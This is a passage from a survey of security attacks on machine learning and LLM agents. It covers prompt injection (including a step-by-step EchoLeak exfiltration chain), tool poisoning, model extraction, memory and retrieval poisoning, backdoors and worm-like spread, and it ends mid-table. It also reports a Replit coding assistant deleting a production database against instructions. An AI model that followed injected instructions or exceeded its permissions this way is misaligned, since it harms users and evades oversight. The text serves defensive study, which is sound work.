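Vassilev and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, altered inputs have made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and made recognition systems misidentify people wearing glasses. An attacker can't control every pixel a camera will record, so the limit on physical changes is more like the size of a sticker. Text also needs a different limit, because an attacker can't shift a word by 0.007. Attackers swap words instead, and the altered message must still serve their purpose. In the case of the mail assistant, an attacker could reword a fake invoice until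 the model treats it as routine.

### Direct prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In the direct form, the attacker types this text into the product. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described two aims of prompt injection: goal hijacking, which makes the model do a different task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's hidden instructions.

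People have bypassed a model's refusals by asking it to play a character without rules, by claiming authority they don't have, and by many other kinds of persuasion. Others have automated the search for inputs that work. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of tokens that made those models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers did not have. This is similar to evasion, since the attacker changes the input to turn a refusal into compliance.

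The risk from direct injection depends on how much more the software can do than the person using it. A customer who tricks the mail assistant reaches only their own mailbox, so the company risks little beyond leaked instructions, a larger computing bill and damage to its reputation. A public chatbot with access to internal records is riskier, because any visitor who tricks it could reach data they have no right to see.

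### Instructions in other people's text

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to use the product. Their paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. They tested Bing's chatbot and applications they had built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, text hidden in a web page changed how the chatbot behaved towards a person who had the page open. They also noted that an attacker could plant a page for a search to find or send the text directly, for instance by email.

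The attack works because a prompt is a single sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, whoever wrote each part, and the model computes only

$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* attributes the problem to architecture, because there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

Database software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which a visitor typed a database command into a form that expected a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for the text. Developers instead mark each part of the prompt and train the model to prioritize the developer's part. This helps, but the model learns the behavior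 from examples, so it can fail on inputs unlike them.

Ignoring every instruction in a letter wouldn't work for the mail assistant either. If a supplier writes "please send the March invoice to our accounts department", a good assistant does what the letter asks. Whether it should depends on who the supplier is and what the invoice contains, and software can't decide that just by recognizing a command.

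The planted text can stay in an agent's stored memory or document collection and do harm later. It can also contain instructions for the model to copy it into outgoing messages.

### EchoLeak, from a received email to leaked data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organization's mail and files. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public reports. The attacker is an outsider who can't use Copilot and can only email the victim.

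The first entry point is the organization's mail service, which accepts the attacker's message. The message has no attachment or malicious program, so ordinary mail filters have nothing to detect. The message is then stored in the mailbox, which is an untrusted data item in Manadhata and Wing's model.

The next entry point is Copilot's search. When the victim later asks Copilot a question, the search may retrieve the attacker's message along with genuine documents and put them all in the prompt. Microsoft had a classifier here to catch injected instructions, but the attacker got past it by wording the message as a request to its human recipient. The message also asked that the answer not mention the email, so the victim would not learn where the odd result came from.

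The model is an indirect entry point because it receives the message from the search. It also processes the secret and the attacker's instructions together. Following the instructions, it writes the most sensitive details from its prompt into a web address on the attacker's server and includes that address in its answer.

Copilot's answer is an exit point, and Microsoft had a filter there that removed links to outside sites. The filter missed one of the ways to write a link in the format Copilot uses for its answers. At this stage the attack would still have needed the victim to click the link.

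The chat window is the next exit point. If the address belongs to an image, the window fetches it automatically, and the request carries the data. The browser was set to load images only from approved sites, which ruled out the attacker's server. But one approved site, which belonged to Microsoft Teams, had a preview service that would fetch any address passed to it. This service, the last exit point, requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it, and the data appeared in the attacker's server records.

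People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the message or click on anything. The attack still requires the victim to use Copilot and the search to retrieve the attacker's message. Blocking the automatic image request would have made the attack require a click, even if the injection still worked.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data out of a production system, which is strong wording for a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

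A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email whose hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from the computers that ran the agent, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops could have missed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it too was fixed before there was any public sign of victims.

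Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so the EchoLeak attacker had to use an image to get data out. The mail assistant can send mail, so an attacker's email would only have to get the model to attach the wrong file to a reply. The file would then leave through the company's normal channel for replies.

### Tools and their descriptions

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic maintains. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, and the host is the application the agent runs in, such as a code editor. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains that users find servers in online registries and add them to the host, and the host turns the model's output into calls to those servers.

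The host puts a description of each tool into the prompt so that the model can determine when to use it, and whoever runs the server writes that description. In a tool poisoning attack, the description contains instructions for the model. The description of a calendar tool, for example, might contain an instruction about what to do with emailed invoices. Because the description is part of the prompt, it can influence how the model handles mail even if the model never uses the calendar tool.

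A tool can also do harm through the results it returns, which enter the prompt as outside text, or through its own code. According to Help Net Security, the publisher of a package called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent users' data out. An agent using the package could have followed every instruction correctly and still leaked the data.

Ox Security, a company that sells software security products, has counted suspicious tools. For its *Plug and Pray* report it analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, covering two large package indexes, MCP servers and agent skills. Skills are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. Infosecurity Magazine gives these figures for the components that Ox flagged:

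| What Ox found | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These are shares of components that already looked suspicious, so the share of all tool servers that carry injected instructions could be much lower than 22%. *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English*, from another vendor, Island, reports signs of manipulation in roughly 1 server in 30, and some of those signs may be harmless. Both companies sell protection against this kind of attack, and neither count includes how many users a bad tool reached.

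Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, compared with 26% for injection or poisoning, so it evidently doesn't class every such instruction as an injection. That seems right, because a skill for filing expense reports has to send data somewhere. A scanner can find these instructions fairly easily, but whether one is malicious depends on what the user wanted.

The zero in the table is less surprising given that skills are mostly text. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarizes a paper by another vendor, Noma Security, on why this makes skills harder to monitor. When an agent calls a tool server, a defender can record the request and response and compare them with known actions. A skill, however, goes straight into the model's prompt, and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

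Comparing each update with the previous version would have caught postmark-mcp. It would miss most of the malicious servers Ox found, because 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw. For 67%, the code ran on the publisher's own machines, where customers can't inspect it.

The host is another place to put a defence. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven MCP hosts and similar programs, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, on six protections:

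- checks on a tool's description before use
- a display of the data the agent is about to pass to the tool
- detection of injected instructions
- warnings to the user
- isolation of whatever the tool runs
- a log for later review

The display helps only if the user can trust it. Island found that 0.8% of servers returned output with control codes that can hide text, move the cursor or rewrite links in the window where a developer reads the results. Text injected this way targets the developer and may not affect the model.

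### What the answers give away

An attacker who only asks questions can learn a good deal about a model from its answers. How much depends on the model's size and on how much detail each answer contains. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2016) shows this for a logistic regression, a simple classifier that might, for example, rate messages as spam. It multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into a probability $p$. If the service returns $p$, the attacker can undo the conversion:

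$\ln\dfrac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$

The attacker chose $x$ and knows $p$, so every query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers. The attacker can therefore recover all the weights of a filter with 1,000 features from 1,001 well-chosen queries. If the service returned only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker would need many more queries.

No one can recover all of a large language model's billions of weights by querying it, but an attacker can recover some of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) targets the last layer, which turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tens of thousands of scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the short list has numbers. By collecting enough lists of scores, Carlini and colleagues worked out the length of the short list and recovered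 the last layer, apart from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output. This cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models. A competitor who wants the model's skills more than its weights can train another model on its answers.

A model's answers can also reveal its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated a very large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected passages to which the model gave suspiciously high probabilities. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were copies of training text, some of which included people's names and contact details. Researchers later extracted training text from ChatGPT with a request that made it drop its usual conversational style. Fine-tuning the model for conversation had evidently made such copying rare without removing the memorized text from the weights.

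Membership inference asks for less, namely whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive by itself. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, then confirming that somebody's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so a crude test is to look for a small error. But some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) corrects for this by training many models with the record and many without it, and comparing how likely the observed error $\ell$ is in each group:

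$\Lambda = \dfrac{P(\ell \mid \text{record was in the training data})}{P(\ell \mid \text{record was not in the training data})}$

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. If the ratio is near 1, the record barely changed the model and the attacker has learned nothing. Ratios near 1 are common for large language models, which are trained on most passages only a few times among billions of others. Duan and colleagues tested such attacks in 2024 on models whose training data is public and found that in most settings the attacks did little better than guessing.

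The mail assistant has little private data to reveal here as long as the company builds it from a public model and trains it only on public letters. But if the company fine-tunes it on customers' mail, one customer's questions could get it to reveal another customer's letters.

Side channels can leak information even to someone who never sees a model's answers. Many chat services send answers token by token. Encryption hides the tokens but not the size of each packet, which reveals how many characters each token has. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained language models to guess text from these lengths. They reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and identified the topic of 55%. Someone on the same café network as a customer could have done the same. Services can prevent this by padding packets to a similar size, which sends slightly more data, or by sending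 tokens in groups, which slightly delays the text.

Attackers can also use response times to learn about other customers' prompts. A service may save the results of processing a prompt so that it can answer faster when another prompt begins with the same text. If customers share those saved results, an attacker can test a guess at someone else's prompt by sending it and checking whether the reply is quick. In 2025, Gu and colleagues found signs of such sharing between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

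### Wearing out the machine and breaking into it

Each token takes computing time, so an attacker can do harm just by making a model do too much computation. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2020) searched for inputs that use as much energy or time as possible, such as text that breaks into many more tokens than its length suggests. One such input made Microsoft's translation service take about six seconds instead of a thousandth of a second. Attackers can add more work to models that reason at length before they answer. *OverThink* (2025) planted distracting puzzles in documents that a model retrieves, which made the model up to 46 times slower on one set of questions, though its answers were still acceptable.

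The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, calls the general problem "unbounded consumption", which covers interrupted service, runaway costs and copying a model through mass queries. It rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks for language model applications, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP advises limiting how many requests one source may make. This works against a person sending thousands of questions, but it does little when a message contains a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, because the requests then come from a legitimate user who asked for a summary of the day's mail.

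The software that runs a model also has ordinary security flaws. In 2024, Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, had one that let an attacker with network access to it write files on the machine and from there run programs. Such an attacker doesn't need to trick the model, because the weights, the prompts and the customers' data are all on the machine.

Developers sometimes disagree about whether such a weakness is a flaw. Ray, which many companies use to spread machine learning work over several computers, accepts jobs without a login. Its developers said it was meant to run only inside a trusted network. Attackers found copies that owners had connected to the Internet and used them for months before the security company Oligo reported it in 2024. A similar argument began in 2026, when OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that a design choice in MCP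 let outsiders run commands on up to an estimated 200,000 servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic said this is not a valid vulnerability. OX doesn't claim that attackers took over the servers.

### What OWASP's 2026 reviews found

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents, with input from more than 100 specialists. The 2025 edition of its review of agent security had described plausible threats. According to Help Net Security, the 2026 edition contains published flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category on the list, and links prompt injection to six of the ten.

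Coding agents account for most of the new material and for 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. In two of the recorded flaws, the attacker used the agent's own protections. Cursor, a code editor with an agent, ran certain approved commands without asking the user, and an attacker who altered their environment could make an approved command deliver something harmful. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's output could change the boundary of the sandbox, the closed-off area meant to contain the agent. The five projects with the most published warnings are n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). These counts are a poor guide to which product is the least safe, because a project with more users and a more open reporting policy will also publish more warnings.

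In OWASP's ranking of threats to language model applications, published in August 2026, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. But Infosecurity Magazine notes that injection would not have made the top ten on a raw count of incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may be right, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if the experts were overrating the risk.

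Part of the gap may come from how people record incidents. When an injected email makes an assistant leak a file, the person writing the report may record it as "sensitive information disclosure", a separate item on the same list. That item ranks second, and the experts and the incident record agree closely on it. Injection's link to six of the ten categories for agents also doesn't show how often injection happens, because it counts the kinds of trouble injection can cause.

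Attackers also have easier options than manipulating the model. SC Media reports that OWASP's summary for the first quarter of 2026 found attackers exploited identities, the software that coordinates agents, and suppliers more than weaknesses in the model alone. The malicious LiteLLM releases in March, which people downloaded nearly 47,000 times, fit that pattern because the attackers didn't need to manipulate a model.

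Near the top of the list, "excessive agency" climbed the most, from sixth place to third. It means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Excessive agency can cause harm without an attacker. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. An attacker who injected a prompt would have had the same permissions.

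### Injection against current models

Developers now train models to resist injected instructions and add classifiers to catch them, and the crude attacks of 2023 mostly fail. Tests of these defences can still mislead, because many use a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

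Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but people still break products built on them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for web browsers, and an agent's stored memory. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

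A low success rate protects less than it seems to when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$1 - (1-p)^k$

At $p = 0.01$, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests, and one who repeats a letter that the classifier always catches will do worse. Sending the mail assistant's customer a hundred letters costs almost nothing, but that many strange letters from one sender might make the customer suspicious before the model fails.

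OWASP advises assuming that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and limiting what it can do when that happens. For the mail assistant, the simplest limit is to have the customer approve each reply and its attachments before the assistant sends them. But customers who bought the assistant to save time may soon approve replies without reading them.

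## Does the division between training time and inference time still hold?

Most classifications of attacks on machine learning separate attacks on training from attacks on the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues call this "one major division" among attacks on generative systems. The division still sorts most attacks correctly, but it works badly when a system continues to learn or store records after release, because a message received during ordinary use can then change its behavior months later.

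### What the division is good for

Knowing whether an attack happened during training or at inference time narrows the list of suspects. The suspects for a training attack are the people who supplied the data, labels, training code or weights, most of whom never touch the running product. The suspects for an inference attack are the people whose text or requests reach the product. For the mail assistant, the first group includes everyone who contributed a business letter, and the second includes everyone who has the customer's address.

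The division also applies to defences. A developer can spend weeks screening training data before releasing a model. A mail filter has to judge each message as it arrives, although the company can improve the filter overnight.

Knowing whether an attack happened at training time or inference time also shows whether the model's weights are still good. Papernot et al.'s *SoK* says that attacks at inference time "do not tamper with the targeted model". If so, a company hit by such an attack can compare its weights file with a saved copy, find no difference and keep using it.

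The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats timing as a dimension separate from its main classification. It adds a third period, deployment time, for attacks on updates, configurations and the points where a model connects to other software. Deployment time overlaps with inference time, since the survey lists membership inference and the extraction of training data under both. It lists neither under training time, so the boundary between training time and inference time stays clear.

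### Backdoors

A backdoor attack spans both periods, because someone plants the backdoor during training and a trigger activates it during use. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives later. An attacker does need both when the trigger is a sticker that they have to put on a stop sign. But Pallakonda and colleagues tied their backdoor to the system date, and Hu and colleagues used a company's name in a file path as the trigger, so an attacker could plant either backdoor and do nothing more.

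The division fits backdoors fairly well. The weights have changed, suppliers are the likely suspects, and the best chance to prevent the attack comes before release. But a company can still defend itself after release. A rule that stops the assistant from sending files to unknown addresses works whether a backdoor or a malicious letter prompted the request. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, records the insertion point and the activation condition separately, so it does not have to assign each attack to one period.

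### Models that keep learning

Some models go on training after release. An online learner answers an input $x_t$ with its current weights $w_t$ and then learns from the same input:

$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, x_t)$

Each message is therefore both an ordinary input at step $t$ and training data for step $t+1$, which allows the slow attacks that Papernot and colleagues described.

For example, suppose an intrusion detector keeps an average of the size of requests and blocks any request more than 10 units above it. After each request it accepts, it moves the average 1% of the way towards that request's size. An attacker who keeps sending requests exactly 10 units above the average raises it by 0.1 each time. After 100 of them, a request 20 units above the original average gets through. Genuine traffic pulls the average back down. If the attacker sends a fraction $f$ of the requests and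 all the others stay at the original average, the detector's average settles at about

$\dfrac{10 f}{1-f}$

units above where it began. That is 10 units if the attacker sends half the traffic, but only about 1 if the attacker sends a tenth. In this example the attacker's share matters a great deal, unlike in the experiments on pretraining, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Yet the three real cases they describe all happened after the systems were released. In 2016, Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter, where it learned from its conversations, and had to take it down in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam classifier. Attackers also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one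 ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, causing VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

All three count as training-time attacks because the models learned from poisoned data. But the likely attackers were users or outsiders rather than suppliers. The problem also extends beyond systems that update after every message. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) that a model in operation needs frequent updating, so its development is a loop.

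### Poisoned retrieval stores

An attacker who poisons a retrieval store leaves the weights alone. Many search programs convert each document $d$ and the question $q$ into lists of numbers, $e(d)$ and $e(q)$, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then gives the model the documents that score highest on

$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \dfrac{e(q)\cdot e(d)}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(d)\|}$

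A planted document therefore competes mainly with other documents about the same subject, and the rest of the store hardly matters.

*CamoDocs* (2026) tests this on a collection of 5,233,329 documents, planting 10 documents for each of 100 questions, or about 0.019% of the collection. The planted documents combine pieces of adversarial and harmless text to make them harder to detect. The paper also tests larger numbers, up to 0.048% of the collection. In every case, the proportion of adversarial documents retrieved was above 92% before any defence filtered the results. Planting more documents could make the attack easier to detect, because one existing defence looks for dense clusters of similar documents.

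The 92% covers retrieval only. For the attack to succeed, the model must also accept what the planted documents claim, and the attacker must guess in advance what people will ask. The mail assistant makes planting documents easy, because anyone can add one to the customer's mailbox by sending a letter. The letter could give the wrong bank details for a supplier, without any hidden instructions.

This is an inference-time attack if attacks are classified by whether they change the weights. But *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across queries or sessions, so restarting the assistant or reinstalling its weights does not remove it. The company has to find the document and delete it. That stops the attack, whereas deleting a poisoned letter from the training data does not fix a model already trained on it.

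### Poisoned agent memory

Many assistants also write notes about their users and read them in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through memory, describes what an agent recalls at the start of session $t$ as

$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the user's new request, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory left by the previous session, and $\rho$ is the system's method for searching that memory. If an agent reads a poisoned document in one session and saves the poisoned part to $M$, it can retrieve that part in a later session without opening the document again.

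In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step of an attack that plants a false memory in an AI assistant, testing six models that were current in early 2026. The attacker controls one document that the assistant reads for its user, and has no access to the weights, the memory or any later session. The document is written to make the assistant save something false about the user, for example that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attack works only if the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it.

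The researchers made 700 pairs of documents and false memories, using documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences or beliefs. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as the use of tools. To test the later steps, they took 400 of the false memories and opened new sessions without the original document. Half the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory.

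The table gives results for the false memories about actions. The storage figures come from tests in which the model decided what to save, and the other two columns cover only related requests.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
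| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Retrieval fell to between 13% and 18% when the request was unrelated to the false memory. A poisoned memory may therefore have no effect for months, until the user raises a related subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories about actions, but it stored 64.2% of those about preferences and beliefs. Over the whole chain, from reading the document to acting on the memory, success on related requests ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model, and from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation.

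Whether the model stored a false memory depended heavily on the software around it. With the same weights, GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in a setup like ChatGPT's but fewer in setups like Claude's or Gemini's. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the attack works on real products but give little indication of how often an untested one would work.

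The attack in an earlier study, Zombie Agents, was easier to dismiss because the agent had to store the same payload hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026). Pulipaka and colleagues' attack needs only one document, although they first searched for wording that worked across many documents and goals.

Agents also trust text more once it is in memory. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) contrasts an ordinary injected prompt, which is untrusted outside input, with a poisoned memory, which the agent treats as part of its own internal state. A filter that examines only incoming text will therefore miss a poisoned memory already in the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. It also finds that saving and retrieving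 memories readily helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

Current defences can help, but not reliably. Kimi K2.6 stored 95.0% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, but 6.2% when it had automatically refined instructions not to save memories from outside documents. When Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the attack to these instructions, the rate rose to 64.6%.

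### Conversations that become training data

If a developer trains new versions of a model on users' conversations and their ratings of its answers, what users submit at inference time can affect the weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers or access the training system.

An attacker who prompts a model and rates its answers can do more than reinforce what the model already does. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt can make it produce the attacker's preferred statement some of the time. The attacker then rates those answers up and the others down. When the developer trains on the ratings, the model becomes more likely to make the statement, even in conversations without the attacker's prompt. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which remained when they were mixed with harmless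 feedback.

An attack through user ratings differs from one by hired raters, whom a developer can at least vet. Its success depends on whether the developer trains on user ratings and how it filters them. If the mail assistant's company fine-tuned on customers' approvals of draft replies, its customers would also supply training data.

The attacker acts only at inference time, when the model works normally, but the result is a training-time attack on the next version. An investigator examining the training period would find a properly run training program and a dataset from the developer's own product.

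### An objection from the division's history

Spring and colleagues cite Papernot and colleagues for the observation that the division between training and test time is heavily biased towards supervised classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They add that the division covers building and validating a model but not deploying it. Papernot and colleagues say that most work on the security of machine learning had dealt with supervised settings, especially classification.

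The division fits an ordinary classifier well, which learns from its examples and then labels one input after another. Unless somebody retrains it, no input affects the next. An assistant that saves notes is different, because one input can affect later ones even if its weights never change.

The division still applies to other kinds of system, which have a training period that attackers can target. The objection is that it is incomplete because it leaves out deployment. Spring and colleagues accept that this omission makes sense for academic research, but it makes less sense for a company that has to run the resulting system.

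### What an attack changes and how long the change lasts

Another approach classifies attacks by what they change and how long the change lasts. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, criticizes earlier surveys for treating attacks as instantaneous events and proposes four classes. T1 attacks take effect within one call to the model, T2 attacks within one session, and T3 attacks across sessions through memory. T4 covers attacks whose payload is in the weights or training data, along with harms that have no separate payload.

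Working alone, Chu sorted 116 papers by this scheme and found no benchmark for T3 or T4. Chu does not claim that any count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. *MemoryDojo* has since begun to fill the gap for T3. T4 is an awkward class because a team can't look for a payload that doesn't exist the way it can look for a poisoned dataset.

A simpler version has three levels: one context, a stored record, and the weights. A change to one context disappears when the session ends. A stored record lasts until somebody deletes or overwrites it, and a change to the weights lasts until further training removes it or the owner restores an older copy. The table classifies the main cases under both schemes.

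| Case | By period | What changes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter with hidden instructions, read once | Inference | One context | The end of the session |
| A backdoor planted in the training data | Training, with the trigger in use | The weights | A clean copy, or enough further training |
| Crafted inputs to an online learner | Arrives in use, counts as training | The weights | An older copy, or enough genuine data |
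| A poisoned document in a retrieval store | Inference | A stored record | Deleting the document |
| A false memory | Inference | A stored record | Deleting the memory |
| Dishonest ratings used for training | Arrives in use, counts as training | A stored record, then the weights | Deleting the ratings before training, or a clean copy after it |

The order of the levels does not always match how long an attack lasts. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending it updates. Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoors planted through these updates disappear if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. A false memory that nobody reads could outlast several versions of the model.

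One attack can also move between levels. An attack in a letter first affects one context, but the assistant may save part of the letter as a memory, and the company may later train on conversations that used the memory. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) treats phase and persistence as separate dimensions, which allows for such cases, but it classifies attacks through the prompt as transient. For the letter, that is accurate only if the assistant doesn't save it.

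### Choosing a scheme

The older division between training time and inference time is better for deciding whom to trust and what to check before release. A company choosing a dataset or a training contractor needs a list of training-time attacks. Knowing that an attack's effects would end up in the weights doesn't tell the company which supplier to examine.

After an incident, the persistence scheme is more useful. If the attack changed only one context, ending the session is enough. If it changed a record, the company has to search its stores and find which sessions used that record. If it changed the weights, the company needs a clean copy or has to try unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training records. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch or from a saved copy. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, which takes less computation but gives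 weaker guarantees.

Neither scheme shows how many people an attack affects. A false memory usually harms one customer, a poisoned document harms everyone who searches the store containing it, and poisoned weights can harm every user of the model.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue already names some attacks by what they change. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) studies attacks on an agent's own stored files and matches them to separate ATLAS entries for poisoning an agent's context, poisoning its memory, and modifying its configuration.

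NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps the division between training time and inference time and fits the hard cases into it. Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as poisoning, while noting that the attacker needs control at both times. They also class the attacks on Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal as poisoning, and warn about online learning. They put the poisoning of retrieval stores under indirect prompt injection, which they define by the attacker's control of a resource that the model reads. That category covers both a web page the model reads once and a document that stays in a company's archive for years. It is an odd fit for a planted document that contains a false statement but no instructions.

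NIST's taxonomy mentions agent memory only in passing, as a feature that agents may have. Vassilev and colleagues said in March 2025 that security research on agents was still in its early stages, and most studies of agent memory came later. A security team that files incidents under NIST's categories should add a field for where the change is stored, or its records will not show whether ending the session was enough to remove it.

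## How does a compromise spread from one model or agent to another?

An agent that reads an injected instruction can pass it on to others, and people often copy stored records and weights without knowing they are compromised. The vocabulary researchers use to describe how computer worms spread between machines fits models and agents fairly well.

### The parts of a worm

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by how they find targets, what carries them there, what activates them, what payload they bring and who would launch them.

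Some worms find targets by scanning, or trying network addresses until one answers. Code Red compromised about 360,000 machines this way in roughly 12 hours. Other worms use a list of targets, which the author may prepare in advance or the worm may find on the infected machine. The Morris worm, for example, read files on infected machines that named other computers. A passive worm waits for victims to make contact or travels along with users' normal activity, which may be slow but creates no unusual traffic.

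A worm's carrier is its means of transmission. Many worms send themselves as part of the break-in. Blaster needed a second connection, which the victim's machine used to fetch the body of the worm. An embedded worm attaches itself to normal messages or replaces them, so the pattern of communication looks unchanged.

How a worm is activated largely determines how fast it spreads. The slowest worms rely on a person being persuaded to open something. Others start when the user does something unrelated, such as logging in, or when a scheduled program such as an automatic updater runs. The fastest worms exploit a flaw in a service that is always on.

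The most common payload is nothing at all, or something that doesn't work. Weaver and colleagues explain that a bug in the propagation code usually stops a worm from spreading, but a bug in the payload doesn't. The possible attackers range from curious students to governments at war, and that list needs no changes for machine learning. The other factors look different there, because a compromise can travel by descent from one model to another, through shared training data, or in messages between agents:

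| Route | How it finds targets | Carrier | Activation | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Developers choose a model to build on | Weights, or a model's outputs | Somebody runs the new model | A backdoor or an unwanted trait |
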